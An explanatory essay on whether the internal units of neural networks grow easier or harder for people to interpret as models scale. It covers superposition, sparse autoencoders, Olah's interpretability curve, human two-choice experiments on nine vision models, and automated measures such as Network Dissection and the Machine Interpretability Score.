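# Whether the units inside neural networks become easier or harder for people to understand as models grow

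## What it means to understand a unit, and why scale might matter

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called parameters, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer, so nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers in the calculation represent. Researchers can study one of these numbers by collecting the inputs that make it large and looking for what they have in common. Sometimes the inputs all show a curve or a dog's head, but in other cases nobody can find a shared feature. Networks have become vastly larger and better over the past decade, and researchers disagree about whether this makes shared features easier or harder to find. Better networks might represent tidier and more recognisable concepts, or they might represent stranger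 ones.

### Layers, activations and units

A network calculates in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and outputs a new list, called the layer's activations. Each element of that list is a neuron.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, which respond to wheels, car windows and fur. A neuron in the next layer multiplies their activations by weights of 1, 1 and −2, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (a common activation function called ReLU). A photograph of a car produces activations of 3, 2 and 0, so the new neuron outputs 5. A photograph of a dog next to a bicycle produces 1, 0 and 4, which total −7 after weighting, so the neuron outputs zero. The new neuron is a car detector, and anyone who knows what its inputs respond to can tell this from its weights.

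Real networks can come close to this cartoon. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They describe a neuron that responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights to every patch of the image and produces a grid of activations where the cartoon had one number. This grid is called a channel, and it corresponds to the cartoon's neuron. A "unit" is any single internal quantity that someone examines on its own, whether a neuron, a channel or a dictionary feature (explained below).

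A network's parameters describe it completely, but people need to understand its units to make sense of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, compare the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. To understand a weight that links two neurons, a person must know what the neurons represent, just as a reader of code must know what its variables represent.

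Understanding a unit means being able to name the property of the input that it responds to, in a way that holds for new inputs. The most thorough example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues generated images that maximise these neurons' activations and got curves. They checked which photographs activate the neurons, tested them on artificial curves, and found that as they rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour started. They also traced how earlier neurons build the detectors and how later ones use them, then set the weights by hand and got a close imitation of the originals. Almost no unit has been studied in this much detail. Comparisons across many models have to use tests that take less work, such as whether a person can predict which inputs will activate the unit.

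Whether people understand a unit depends partly on the hypotheses they bring to it. One group of neurons at first baffled the same team. These neurons turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of their patch of the image and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that helps locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. They looked simple once someone had the right hypothesis.

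### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Other neurons remain hard to interpret even after close study. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. They differ from neurons that have one meaning but have been mislabeled. Olah gives the example of a supposed golden retriever detector that turns out to respond to floppy, U-shaped ears on several breeds. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to understand than mislabeled ones do, because the ambiguity multiplies across connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

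The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a car". Polysemantic neurons could also have other causes, such as features failing to line up with neurons by chance. InceptionV1 provides some suggestive evidence for superposition. The network spreads the car feature from the clean detector described above over several neurons in the next layer that mostly respond to dogs, instead of passing it to another clean car detector.

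A layer can hold more features than it has neurons without scrambling them if it represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

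Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives a false 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far corners gives about −0.81. Subtracting a small constant from each reading brings the false positive ones down to zero or below, and the ReLU then sets all negative readings to zero. This can fail when two features are active together, because their false readings add up. If features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, this happens rarely enough that representing the extra features is still worthwhile. More generally, the paper describes a small network that noisily imitates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

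Size is already part of that picture, because Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but prefer it to defining features as whatever people find understandable. Their reason is that a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises, and that should count as a feature too.

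### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary features

If features are directions and not neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large set. It has two parts. The encoder takes the layer's activation vector x and computes a much longer vector f, with one entry per candidate feature. The decoder adds up the features' directions, each weighted by its entry in f, to produce x̂, an approximation of x:

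f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and all four come out of training. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of f, which penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once or giving them large values. The dictionary for a layer of 500 neurons might have several thousand features, with a few dozen active on any one input. Researchers examine each dictionary feature as they would a neuron, by collecting the inputs that activate it.

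This loss does not measure whether people can understand the features. Researchers hope that sparse features will also be meaningful, but they have to check that separately. They also choose the length of f and the size of λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Comparing the dictionary features of a small model with those of a large one therefore also means comparing two autoencoders, and the result depends a good deal on whether the researchers treated the two models alike.

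### Four things that "bigger" can mean

Talk of bigger or more advanced models runs together four quantities that can move separately.

Scale can refer to a network's parameter count, which is the number of adjustable constants in it, or to the amount of training data, which is how many images or words it learned from. It should be clear which one a claim about scale refers to. Capability is measured performance on tasks, such as the share of photographs that a classifier labels correctly. It usually rises with scale but can rise without it. For example, InceptionV1 classifies ImageNet photographs better than AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, even though it has roughly a tenth of the parameters.

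A layer's depth, meaning how far it lies from the input within one network, is distinct from the network's size. Early layers of InceptionV1 have units that detect edges and curves, and later layers have units that detect floppy ears and wheels. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues found that early layers of language models turn raw fragments of text into meanings, middle layers represent more abstract features, and late layers turn abstractions back into words. Units in late layers may be harder to name than units in early ones, but that doesn't show whether large networks are harder to understand than small ones. Large networks tend to have more layers, so a study that samples units from throughout a network can easily confuse the effects of depth and size.

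### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led the OpenAI team behind the InceptionV1 work and later moved to Anthropic, drew a curve of how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is. Evan Hubinger (2019) described the curve to a wider audience in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that the account was his own interpretation. Olah commented on the post that he found the account pretty accurate.

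The curve of interpretability against model strength starts high, because very simple models such as linear regressions have coefficients that are easy to read. It then drops into what people came to call the valley of confused abstractions, where models are too weak to express the concepts their task calls for and use muddled approximations instead. The curve climbs again as models get stronger, because they can express the proper concepts, which tend to be ones that people share. Hubinger's example is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. Somewhere around human-level performance the curve turns down again, because the models' concepts, though still crisp, become alien to people.

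People may still be able to understand "alien" concepts. When a commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah called his answer wild speculation but said he hoped people could understand its concepts with effort. He pictured the downward slope as a series of concepts that are extremely useful to anyone who learns them but take more and more work to learn. Hubinger thought the final drop might disappear altogether if the human overseer had AI assistance.

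Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, was not persuaded. He wrote that image classifiers do seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how the network builds them. He also pointed out that a system can use ordinary concepts that are still hard to find in its wiring, so the curve merges two separate questions. People easily understand each other's concepts, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from neurons and chemistry. This distinction seems right, and it matters for every comparison between models, because a unit that nobody can name might hold either a strange concept or a mix of pieces from several familiar ones.

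Olah later put much less weight on the curve than his readers had. In December 2022 a discussion post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, asked whether it applied to language models, and Olah answered that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously". He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition based on a few informal impressions. He thought a model that reads handwritten digits was easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Large convolutional models for digits and small pictures seemed perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet noticeably better, and InceptionV1 better still. The architecture, size, training data and task all change between the first of these models and the last, so even if the trend is real, these examples can't show what causes it.

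Olah listed several possible causes. The original idea was that weak models cannot express the true concepts. Overfitting could also be a cause, because a model that memorises individual training examples may have less readable features, and ImageNet is harder to memorise than a set of digits. Or the later models may have less superposition. These causes might reinforce one another. A memorised example is about as sparse as a feature can be, which makes it well suited to superposition, and the muddled features that a weak model uses in place of the true concepts might be well suited to it too. Finally, the pattern might be peculiar to vision models, or to the ones he studied. He suspected a mixture of causes, but for language models he thought superposition was the main one, because their features seem to be much sparser than those of vision models.

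The sharpest objection in the 2022 discussion came from Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher. He pointed out that tiny image models are really hard to interpret, while tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) are fairly easy, and easier than large ones, so the curve has the wrong shape for language. The post's writer replied that one-layer transformers might belong with linear regression on the first peak, with the big language models of the day still in the valley. That is possible, but if nobody can say in advance where a model belongs on the horizontal axis, then a rise, a fall and a flat line all fit the curve somewhere. One commenter suggested plotting how much capability people can explain instead of what share of the model they can explain. The two measures can differ, because a tiny transformer might be almost fully understood and still do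 very little.

### What to look for

The curve bundles together several predictions that are easier to test apart.

One reason scale might matter is that larger networks have more neurons. If neurons are hard to understand because features have to share them, a larger network could give more features a neuron of their own, which should make its neurons easier to name. But a larger network may also represent more features. Sharing falls only if the number of neurons grows faster than the number of features worth storing, and the theory doesn't guarantee that.

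Scale might also matter because more capable models learn better concepts. If weak models learn muddled substitutes for the right concepts, then units should become easier to name as capability rises, even between models with the same number of parameters. This should be true of dictionary features as well as neurons, since a good autoencoder removes much of the overlap between concepts and shows the concepts themselves.

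The last prediction points the other way, because more sophisticated concepts could be harder to recognise, however cleanly the network stores them. This could happen even in models that do not outperform people. Olah remarked under Hubinger's post that ordinary image classifiers had taught him a great deal about telling dog breeds apart, and a unit that is obvious to a dog breeder may look like noise to a paid labeller. Of the predictions, this one matters most to anyone who hopes to learn from a model by inspecting it. Olah and his colleagues call this idea microscope AI. People would train a network to predict some part of the world, then examine its internals and use what it has learned. The concepts most worth extracting this way are the ones people do not already have, which an observer is least likely to recognise on sight.

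## Nine vision models tested on human subjects

Olah based his curve on informal impressions of a handful of models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) instead ran an experiment on units from nine image classifiers. They showed people what activates each unit and counted how often those people could tell which of two new photographs would activate it more.

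The researchers had two reasons to think bigger models might be easier to understand. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on more images make decisions more like people's, so they might also rely on features people would recognise. Larger models might also need less superposition. But people did about equally well on all nine models, and if anything slightly worse on the newest ones.

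### The two-choice task

Researchers often generate artificial images that strongly activate a unit and publish them as pictures of what the unit responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised the task to answer a narrower question, whether these images help people predict a unit's activations.

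Zimmermann and colleagues kept the format. In each trial, a person sees nine reference images on the right of the screen that activate a unit strongly, and nine on the left that activate it weakly. Two more photographs, the query images, are in the middle, and the person has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly rather than weakly. The choice is easy if all the images on the right contain wheels and only one query image does, but the person has to guess if the images on the right have nothing obvious in common. People also rate their confidence from 1 to 3, and they see the correct answer after each trial. They don't need to know anything about neural networks, because the instructions only ask them to match query images with reference images.

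The share of correct answers is the unit's two-choice score. Someone who guesses every time will score about 0.5.

The reference images are either natural or synthetic. Natural ones are the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most (or least). Synthetic ones, called feature visualizations, come from an algorithm that starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise (or lower) the unit's activation. In theory, synthetic images should be more informative because they should contain only what affects the unit's activation, while photographs contain many things at once. For example, the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers will mostly show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. The query images are photographs in both conditions.

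In practice, photographs worked better. Borowski and colleagues tested GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. People chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as reference images and 82% with synthetic images, and they were close to chance with no reference images. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, which suggested that later studies could use ordinary online workers.

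One of the 2020 results should make readers a little wary of the task. Borowski and colleagues included some units that earlier researchers had singled out as especially interpretable, and these scored only slightly, and not statistically significantly, higher than randomly chosen ones. Random units may be about as readable as the singled-out ones, or the task may be too easy to separate them. They deliberately chose query images from the extremes, to measure the best performance people could reach, and admitted that they were often surprised when participants found the correct image.

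### Models, units and participants

The nine models run from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Zimmermann and colleagues chose them to vary four things:

- **Parameter count**, which grows about thirteenfold from the smallest model to the largest.
- **Architecture.** ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, WideResNet-50 has wider layers, and DenseNet-201 has many more of them. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.
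- **Training data.** Most of the models learned from about a million labelled ImageNet photographs. Clip ResNet-50 and Clip ViT-B have the same basic architectures as two of the others but learned from 400 million images with captions.
- **Robustness.** One copy of ResNet-50 had training that makes it resist adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Earlier researchers had found that such training improves synthetic images.

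The team picked 84 units at random from each model. They first drew a layer and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers and drawing from all units at once would have favoured those layers. A model's average score therefore gives each eligible layer roughly equal weight.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each did at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones mixed with five obvious ones that anybody paying attention should get right. For each model and each kind of reference image, the team kept recruiting until 63 people had passed the quality checks. Those 63 people gave 2,520 answers, or 30 answers from 30 different people for each of the 84 units.

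The team excluded people who missed more than one of the obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or picked the image in the same position more than 90% of the time. It kept 76,000 of the 133,310 responses it collected. About 10,600 of the rest were discarded only because the worker had already taken part. The team released all the responses, including the discarded ones, and the images people saw as a dataset called *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The dataset covers 767 units, and other researchers have used it to check automatic measures of interpretability against human answers.

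### How precise the scores are

Suppose that 24 of the 30 people who see a unit answer correctly. Its score is p = 24/30 = 0.80. If the answers are independent, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20/30) ≈ 0.073

and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.94. If people were only guessing, they would get 24 or more right for about one unit in 1,400, so the reference images almost certainly helped. But 30 answers can't distinguish a unit that people read fairly well from one that they read very well.

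Averages over a whole model are steadier, because the errors of 84 units partly cancel. In a pilot with the researchers and their lab colleagues as participants, the standard deviation was 0.15. That gives a model's average a standard error of 0.15/√84 ≈ 0.016, and the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.023. A true gap of four or five percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

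Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a gap of ten points would matter in practice and chose the number of units so that they would be likely to detect a gap of that size. Their finding of no practically relevant difference between models therefore rules out large differences but not small ones.

### No gain from size, data or accuracy

With natural reference images, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every model. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised the score. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

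The team treats this as a hint that modern models have lost interpretability in exchange for accuracy. They go further on the project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, calling GoogLeNet more interpretable than the other eight models. That seems too strong, since with natural images most differences between pairs of models are not statistically significant. The team also took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layers of each block, following earlier studies, but sampled the other convolutional networks more broadly. If units at the ends of blocks are easier to interpret, this difference in sampling alone could give GoogLeNet a small lead.

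The units of more accurate models weren't easier to understand either. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranges from about 60% to 85%, and it had no visible relationship with the two-choice score for natural images. For synthetic images, the score fell as accuracy rose. The team found much the same when they replaced accuracy with a measure of how closely each model's decisions match people's.

The decline for synthetic images is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on seven models, because Zimmermann and colleagues could not produce coherent synthetic images for the two vision transformers without a published method that adds large-scale noise, a step they considered hard to justify. The image generator had also been developed mostly on GoogLeNet. They found that its old settings worked badly on other networks, so they wrote a procedure that picks the most important settings separately for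 each unit, but they acknowledged that they could not revisit every design choice. Some of GoogLeNet's advantage may therefore come from the generator's design. Robust training did help with synthetic images, and the robust ResNet-50 beat every model except GoogLeNet. Photographs were still more helpful than synthetic images for all seven models.

The nine models include InceptionV1 but not the weaker AlexNet, so the experiment covers only part of Olah's curve and can't show whether interpretability rose out of the valley. It does show that any such rise did not continue through the next several years of better classifiers, at least for single units.

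Units within a model differ far more in clarity than the models do. Some units were clear to nearly everyone, while people could only guess at others. The team tried to predict which units are clear from how concentrated a unit's activation is in one part of the image and from how often the unit is inactive, but neither predicted the scores reliably. The second failure is notable because rarely active units are often assumed to respond to one specific thing, which should make them easy to name.

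### Less extreme images

A score of 80% may overstate how well people understand most units, because the standard test only uses photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activation. To build the trials for a unit, the team ranked about a million ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activate it. The top 180 supplied the strong reference images, and the next 20 supplied the strong query images. The team chose the weak images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

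The team repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, using less extreme query images but the same kind of reference images. In the medium version, the strong query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so roughly 10,000 photographs activated the unit more strongly. The hard and very hard versions used the 95th and 85th percentiles.

Accuracy dropped sharply even in the medium version, although a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost any other does. With synthetic reference images, harder queries pushed people close to chance. Nearly all units got worse as the queries got harder, but a good score on the easy version said little about how far a unit would fall. (By mistake, the team didn't use exactly the same units at every difficulty. When they restricted the comparison to the 63 units that all versions shared, accuracy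 still fell steeply.)

The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing when its activation is extreme and another when it is merely high, because the reference images would then be no guide to the query images. The team argued that such a unit should have separate peaks in its distribution of activations, but that the distributions they plotted have a single peak and taper off smoothly.

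This reply is limited because the plots show 15 units from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder tests used the two ResNets. A polysemantic neuron could also produce a smooth distribution if, for example, it responded most to cat faces and somewhat less to car fronts, with enough overlap that no second peak appeared. But even if the objection is right, the result still means that people who have seen a unit's top images can't say much about its ordinary behaviour. They would need to understand the ordinary activations too in order to follow a network's calculation, because those also feed into the next layer.

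The harder tests covered only two of the nine models, both versions of ResNet-50. The other seven look alike on easy queries but might differ on harder ones.

### Early and late layers

Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores within each layer and correlated them with the layer's position in the network, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Seven of the nine models showed no substantial trend. The correlations ranged from −0.16 for WideResNet to 0.28 for GoogLeNet, and none was significant.

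The two CLIP models were the exceptions. Their scores rose towards the later layers, with correlations of 0.39 for CLIP ResNet and 0.64 for CLIP ViT, both clearly significant. The same architectures trained on ImageNet alone had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.26.

The team suggests that training on huge datasets might make later layers easier to read and early layers harder, which would explain how the pattern across layers could change while the average stayed the same. But the CLIP models also learn a different task. They match images with captions, while the ImageNet models sort photographs into fixed categories. Captions are made of words that people use to describe what they see, so the final layers of a caption-matching model could plausibly contain things that people can name. Because the two CLIP models differ from the ImageNet models in both data and task, the experiment can't separate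 these explanations.

Even so, an average across layers can hide opposite trends. More data could have seemed to make units easier to understand if a researcher had sampled only late layers, and harder if they had sampled only early ones.

### Can nine models settle the question?

The models' parameter counts span only a factor of 13, which is small by the standards of machine learning. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, already existed at the time of the study, but Zimmermann and colleagues could not test it because its developers had not released its weights. They argued that, given the trends in their results, testing more models would probably not change their findings much. That is a reasonable guess for models a little larger than theirs, but a flat trend over a factor of 13 is weak evidence about models 250 times larger. The amount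 of training data varies much more, by a factor of about 400, but only the two CLIP models represent the upper end.

The effect of size is also hard to isolate because the models differ in many other ways. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B, for example, have different layer designs and training methods, so newer designs could be making units harder to understand and hiding a benefit from size. The most useful comparison for size is probably ResNet-50 against WideResNet-50, which differ mainly in the width of their layers. If superposition makes neurons hard to understand, widening the layers should help, but it made no practically relevant difference. This is evidence against the simplest version of the superposition argument, though the wider network may have used its extra neurons to store extra features.

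Another limit is the small sample of units. Some of the same researchers have since tried to remove this limit by automating the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). The companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describes the 2023 comparison as "a noisy average over a few units for a few models".

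Zimmermann and colleagues could not rule out the possibility that large models are already interpretable and that researchers just haven't found the right way to explain them. They argued that they had used the two best and most popular methods, in a task that closely resembles what interpretability researchers do, and had seen no improvement with either. But they accepted that another method might lead to different conclusions, because the two methods agreed only partly about which units are readable.

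### Single units or directions

The experiment's main assumption is that features align with single units. The team acknowledged this and argued that because people did much better than chance, looking at single units can't be entirely misguided. They added that features could still be stored in other ways. If features are directions instead, a test of single units partly measures how well features align with those units, which could hide a real improvement in the features themselves.

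There is some evidence that this happens. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used the human answers from the nine-model study to check an automatic measure based on how similar a unit's top images look. They applied the measure to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images. Directions found by clustering the layer's activations scored higher than its neurons, and still did when the queries got harder. The measure matches human answers only moderately well, even in the early layers where it works best, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

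Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested people on the ResNet-50 neurons that Zimmermann and colleagues had used, with small adjustments. People scored 78.8%, similar to the roughly 83% in the earlier study. Colin and colleagues also found a related direction for each neuron. They collected the 300 images that activate the neuron most, used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. This method does a similar job to a sparse autoencoder. People scored 83.5% with these directions.

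They also noticed that people can pass the test without understanding the unit. If the strong images all show fish and the weak images all show dogs, a person can pick the fish photograph without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose weak reference images from the same categories as the strong ones, or from closely related categories. The score for neurons fell to 76.2% and the score for directions was 85.1%, so the gap between them nearly doubled. They thought this only partly fixed the problem, because some trials still seemed solvable by category. The same shortcut may also have raised every model's score in the nine-model comparison, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

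Colin and colleagues then ran the corrected test on VGG16, an older convolutional network. The two networks were indistinguishable when judged by their neurons (76.2% for ResNet-50 and 77.1% for VGG16), but ResNet-50 scored higher when judged by directions (85.1% to 81.5%). Its directions were also spread over more neurons, which fits the idea that ResNet-50 has more superposition and that superposition had been hiding its clearer features. Directions became easier to read in later layers of both networks, while neurons showed no significant trend.

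This directly challenges any conclusion drawn from neurons alone, but it involves only two networks, and ResNet-50's lead of 3.6 points is well short of the ten that Zimmermann and colleagues thought would matter in practice. ResNet-50, which had the clearer directions, is also the smaller and more accurate network. It has about a fifth as many parameters as VGG16 and classifies 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 72% for VGG16. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) has since extended human testing to the features of newer vision models.

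## Automated scores for the units of many vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues spent at least $12,000 on their human comparison of nine vision models. With an automatic score, researchers can measure every unit in a model, so they can compare far more models with much less noise.

The two best-known scores seem to disagree. Newer and more accurate classifiers have more recognisable units under Network Dissection, but accurate classifiers do slightly worse under the Machine Interpretability Score. Most of this disagreement arises because the two methods count different things.

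### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started from a fixed list of things that people have names for. They merged several labelled image collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records which part of a photograph shows a lamp and which shows the wall behind it.

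They then treated each unit of a convolutional network as if its job were to find one of these concepts:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels of every concept.

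The comparison uses a ratio called intersection over union, with the pixels added up across the dataset:

overlap = (pixels that are both active and part of the concept) / (pixels that are either)

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, wheels cover 600 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both sets. Together the sets contain 400 + 600 − 100 = 900 pixels, so the overlap is 100/900 ≈ 0.11. Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04, so this unit counts as a wheel detector.

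That cut-off is lenient. With the same two areas, 39 shared pixels would be enough, so a unit could count as a wheel detector even if 90% of its active pixels were outside the wheels. But a much stricter cut-off would reject good detectors of common things, because each unit is active on only about 0.5% of positions. If sky covered 10% of all pixels, a unit that responded only to sky would still score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

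If a unit passes the cut-off for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest overlap. A layer's score, called its number of unique detectors, is the number of different labels its units receive, so ten units that all detect dogs add one to the score.

The labels are only moderately good. Bau and colleagues showed online workers the image patches that most activate a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the descriptions. These figures leave out units that people couldn't describe, which were about a quarter of the units in the last convolutional layer and two-fifths of those in the first.

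### Which networks have more detectors

Bau and colleagues compared four designs at their last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later added DenseNet-161, which came second. The order fits Olah's impression that GoogLeNet is easier to read than AlexNet. It doesn't follow parameter count, since GoogLeNet ranks above AlexNet with far fewer parameters.

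However, the ranking depends on how one counts. A layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, and when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 came first. They preferred the raw count because it reflects the variety of concepts in a layer, but they acknowledged that it might favour large networks. The ratio is more useful for judging whether a randomly chosen unit will make sense, and it is closer to what the human experiments measured.

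The team also froze each network, trained a simple classifier on the activations of its last convolutional layer, and tested it on new tasks such as recognising what people in a photograph are doing. Networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate. But the networks fall into two clusters, those trained on human labels and those trained without them, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters.

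The training task had a large effect even when the network's design stayed the same. AlexNet developed more detectors when trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, than when trained to classify objects. Bau and colleagues suggested that this is because a scene contains many objects. Versions of AlexNet that learned without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these, trained to colour grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained a small ResNet to write captions and found many object detectors in its last layer. This fits the idea that captions helped make the late layers of the CLIP models readable.

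Units in deeper layers respond to different kinds of concepts. In the first layer of AlexNet, people could describe 57 units, of which 36 responded to colours and two to objects. In the fifth layer, they could describe 194, of which 12 responded to colours and 114 to objects. The other designs also had more object and scene detectors in deeper layers.

Bau and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers that normally follow it. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the layer had many more unique detectors, as one would expect if narrow layers force concepts to share units. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts. If the number of concepts stayed roughly level between 768 and 2,048 units, the share of units that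 contributed a new one fell by more than half.

The researchers suggested that the plateau may occur because AlexNet cannot separate any more concepts, or because no more separate concepts help to classify scenes. The experiment tests the effect of width, not total size. The fully connected layers hold most of AlexNet's parameters, so the widened network probably had fewer parameters than the original.

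### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues also asked whether single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions in a layer's activation space. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were just as interpretable as single units.

Suppose one unit responds to wheels and another to fur. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees produces one new unit that responds to the sum of their activations and another that responds to the difference. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but neither new unit has a single meaning.

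When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above a rotated layer and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without the rotation. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate even though one has far more readable units.

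This is good evidence that units are more meaningful than random directions, but it doesn't show that they are the most meaningful directions available. The directions that Colin and colleagues chose in their human experiments were clearer than the neurons they started from.

Training methods can have a similar effect. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced its number of detectors. Bau and colleagues guessed that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. If so, a trend across generations of models could partly reflect changes in training methods unrelated to size or the quality of the models' concepts.

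### A similarity function takes the two-choice test

The Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no list of concepts. It keeps the two-choice task but replaces the person with DreamSim, a function that rates how similar two images look. DreamSim compares the images' representations in several vision networks tuned to match human judgements of similarity.

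For each query image q, the method calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

Suppose the strongly activating query image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its Δ is 0.3. The weakly activating query image has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, so its Δ is −0.1. The first image fits the strong references better by 0.4, and the method favours the correct answer. A formula turns this difference into a probability:

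p = σ(α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating query images, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with the difference, and the team set it using 5% of the units that people had already judged. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

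The score predicts human answers for individual units well. Its correlation with the units' two-choice scores in the nine-model study is 0.80. Those human scores are noisy because each is based on about 30 answers, and the team estimated that this noise would limit even a very good measure to a correlation of about 0.82.

Averages over whole models agree even more closely, with a correlation of 0.98. However, this correlation is calculated over 14 experimental conditions, because the human study tested two of the models in several settings. People did much worse when the query images were less extreme, so some of the agreement probably reflects differences in test difficulty rather than differences between models. Two older similarity functions also reached about 0.98 on the averages, although one of them reached only about 0.5 on individual units.

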